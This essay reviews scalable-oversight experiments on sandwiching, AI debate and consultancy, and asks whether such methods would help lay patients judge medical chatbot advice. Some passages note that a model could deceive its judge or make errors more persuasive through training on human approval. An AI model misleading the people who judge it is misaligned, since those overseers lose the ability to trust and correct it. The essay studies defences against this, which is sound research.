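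*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed sandwiching, with health advice as the opening example. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to contain enough medical knowledge to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

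Cotra suggested practising oversight on tasks where experts exist. For example, people who cannot code could supervise a model that writes software, and try to match the judgements software engineers would make. They could have other AI models explain technical terms, or split the problem among many people. A method that works without the experts' help might also work on an AI that surpasses every expert. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a recent version of this set-up, non-experts direct an AI that writes software, and an expert who took no part in producing the result evaluates it.

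The Oxford trial of medical chatbots involved the same three parties. Participants using the chatbots did worse than the models alone, whereas in the first sandwiching experiment, participants using a model did better than the model alone.

### The first test and a second look at its data

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions that tested either factual knowledge or comprehension of long texts. People did substantially better with the assistant than without it, and also better than the assistant alone. Bowman and colleagues considered chatting a trivial method, and took its success as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models.

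These participants had therefore done better than they would have by simply accepting the model's answers, unlike the dermatologists using CORA. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found little support for this. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

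Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30 of 100 answers for certain, and the AI gets 70 right, spread evenly over the questions. If she answers those 30 herself and accepts the AI's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right, she gets 79 right. She scores higher than the AI without finding a flaw in anything it wrote. But if a later model also knows the 30 answers she knows, this strategy won't raise her score above the model's.

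The message counts do not prove that people did this. People probably also sent more messages about questions they found hard, and got more of those wrong because they were hard. Conversation length made no difference on the reading questions, so the improvement there needs another explanation. Still, the reanalysis matters for lay users, who know few of the answers in the field they ask about.

### Questions that people could not answer alone

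For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants would know little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They answered alone, questioned the model, and answered again.

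Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's own 75%. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Together with the average accuracies, this implies that they rejected about 38% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. People then do better than accepting every AI answer only if this ratio exceeds the AI's odds of being right, which were 3 to 1 here.

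This pattern is common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but better than either alone when the people were better.

Half of the 192 participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an unplanned analysis, they did better when the model was wrong and not measurably worse when it was right. Those who had not read the arguments gave slightly better probability estimates, because they trusted the model more and it was usually right.

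Some participants did catch errors by questioning the model. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong earlier. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

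In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and argument by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. The lists did not help. Freelancers who received them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

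The online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong and even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which finding support for any part of an answer made people surer of all of it. The man with specks in his eye could easily do the same. A search would confirm most of what the chatbot had told him about floaters, and that would reassure him about its conclusion.

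Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored higher than every one of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With ten people, the average could easily be off by nine points in either direction, but it is no evidence that reading the AI's answer first helped.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the system arguing for the truth should usually win, and systems trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly.

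Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for a single answer. They usually assign that answer, which is correct half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses the answer itself, as an ordinary chatbot does.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, using questions on ten technical subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For one question, judges had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded research into them and then lost interest. Each judge chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy experiment, the judge instead questioned a single copy that argued for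 an assigned statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after, out of 100 | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The debates corrected many more judges than they misled, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The consultant corrected about as many judges as it misled, as one would expect if judges could not tell when it was arguing for a falsehood. It also raised judges' confidence more than the debates did.

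The size of the benefit is uncertain. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%, so by the end it may have been doing no better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, although the difference in how much their scores changed probably is not. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

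Combining judges' votes worked better. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. In a separate experiment, real groups discussed the debate afterwards, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy.

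Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a pooled sample, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, but debates did not reliably help them. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

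### Judges with strong opinions

Many people have firm views about vaccines and masks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using references, and the judges could question both.

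Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference came mainly from people with mainstream beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy to 71%, but an assigned consultant lowered it from 63% to 56%. They may have done worse with a consultant because they were more willing to trust an adviser that cited references. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

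The consultancy judges could tell right advice from wrong only a little, and slightly less well than the dermatologists. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge adopted the right answer 74.7% of the time. When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. These rates add up to 124%, compared with 129% for the dermatologists and 100% for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

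### Why the baseline matters

The results of Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Recchia and colleagues, who found no overall advantage from showing both sides. Much of the difference comes from what each study compared with two-sided argument. A consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time gives far worse advice than a chatbot that is usually right, so two-sided argument can outperform the consultant much more easily.

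We can use Rahman and colleagues' figures to estimate how much this matters. Their judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these two rates to advisers of different quality.

| How often the adviser is right | Judges' estimated accuracy | Accuracy from accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
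| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

Debate gave 70% accuracy, which is better than the adviser that is right half the time, the same as the one that is right 70% of the time, and worse than the one that is right 90%. The estimate is rough because people would probably follow an adviser more readily if they knew it was usually right, and an AI's own mistakes may be more or less convincing than the ones researchers assign.

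Carro and colleagues' study has a similar gap. The five commercial models used as judges picked the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. A human participant who accepted any one model's answers would, on average, have done far better than the 57.6% participants achieved after a debate, or the 65.3% achieved by weighted voting.

Debate can still be useful to safety researchers, who want a method that works even when nobody knows whether the AI is honest and deferring to it would be risky. For them, the important result is that arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong. But a patient choosing between a debate and a good chatbot needs to know which leads to better decisions overall. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a scalable-oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern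 frontier model.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Such verdicts could replace lay ratings as training rewards. Compared with open consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

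The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it wrote. In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairings, they did so in 16% to 53%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

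Earlier debate experiments also had conflicting results, partly because access to evidence differed. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit over answering directly when the debaters had no extra information. Rahman and colleagues report that non-expert human judges reached 88% accuracy in one experiment with a hidden text. Debaters in such experiments can quote the text, and software can verify the quotations. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge evidence that anyone can read, as with the chatbot citations that linked to a short analysis.

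### How the patient differs from the research judge

An eye doctor could settle the question about the man's specks in a single visit. The man is judging alone only because an appointment takes money or time. A method for helping patients therefore only has to show them when they need the doctor. If an AI surpassed every expert, there might be nobody who could settle the question, and a method for supervising it would have to produce the right verdict by itself.

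The patient's problem is also much easier to study because doctors can score a patient's decisions, as they did in the Oxford trial. Once an AI gives answers that no expert can assess, researchers can score its judges only where there is another test, such as running a program. For other questions, they will have to assume that a method that worked on easier ones still works.

Researchers can choose and train their judges. Rahman and colleagues selected their 68 participants from 650 candidates. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Recchia and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on questioning the model and replaced those who rushed or misunderstood the instructions. A health service cannot replace a patient who skims the answer because he is frightened or in pain, though he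 has far more reason to care about the result than someone paid by the hour.

The same accuracy can also be useful in training but inadequate in a consultation. A developer pools many verdicts, so training can favor the right answer even if only a small majority of verdicts do. In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, the right answer would score 0.35 below the wrong one if judges preferred it 41.3% of the time, and 0.31 above if they preferred it 57.6% of the time. This applies only to the average question. On questions where most judges still prefer the wrong answer after a debate, pooling their verdicts would reward that answer. A patient makes a single decision, and with 57.6% accuracy he has about a 42% chance of getting it wrong. A developer who finds a research judge unreliable can also discard that judge's verdicts and retrain the model, but a patient who loses his sight may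 not recover it.

Unlike most research judges, patients know things the AI does not. The man, for example, knows that his specks appeared suddenly. In the debate experiments, the question contained everything needed to answer it. But two AI systems given only half of the man's symptoms could argue skilfully for two wrong answers. Any debate about a patient would therefore have to begin with good questions to the patient, like those that improved accuracy in *SymptomAI*. People who supervise powerful AI may also know things it does not, since someone who asks for software knows best what it is for.

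Safety researchers must also plan for an AI that tries to mislead its judge. Most errors by medical chatbots are probably not deliberate, although training on human approval can make those errors more persuasive. A patient might therefore benefit from a method that would fail against an AI intent on deceiving them, such as asking the same question in two ways and looking for a contradiction.

### Whether two-sided argument would help a patient

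The man with the specks would probably have benefited from a second AI that opposed the first and argued for urgent care. It would have mentioned the risk of a torn retina, and he would not have needed to work out which AI knew more about eyes. A missed tear is much worse than a wasted trip, so being unable to refute the second AI's argument would have been reason enough to go.

The same reasoning would send many people to the doctor who don't need care that day, because one side of a debate always has to argue for urgency. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people with some symptom need care that day, and people choose correctly 70% of the time after a debate, whether or not they need care. Fifteen people would wrongly stay at home, and 285 would go unnecessarily. If they instead always followed an adviser that is right 90% of the time in both groups, the figures would be 5 and 95.

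A critic that is free to agree would raise fewer false alarms. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, not by inventing objections. Because the first critique provided almost all the benefit, a chatbot could have a second model check its answer once and show the patient any objection. This would take little computation, but the second model might share the first one's mistakes. Like the judges that failed to benefit, the patient also could not check the objection himself. The objection might still help him if it led to a simple question, such as whether the specks had appeared suddenly.

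The order in which judges see the arguments could also matter. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges who already know, or can guess, the AI's answer may be biased before any oversight method begins. A patient who has read a reassuring answer may treat the objection that follows as an afterthought. Showing both views together, or withholding the answer until the critic has finished, might reduce this bias.

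The closest evidence on lay users comes from Rahman and colleagues' study, which used claims about COVID-19, and Recchia and colleagues' study, which used questions on medicine and law. Participants judged statements or textbook cases, and none had to describe their own symptoms or bear the consequences of a decision. Neither study included financial decisions.

A trial modelled on the Oxford one could come closer to real use. It could randomly assign people to a chatbot's answer alone, the answer with a critic's comments, or a full debate, and record what level of care they chose. It would need to count unnecessary visits as well as missed emergencies, since a debate could reduce one by increasing the other. It could also offer a call with a nurse to anyone still unsure after reading both sides. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, less confident judges were wrong more often, so the offer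 would tend to reach the people who most needed it.
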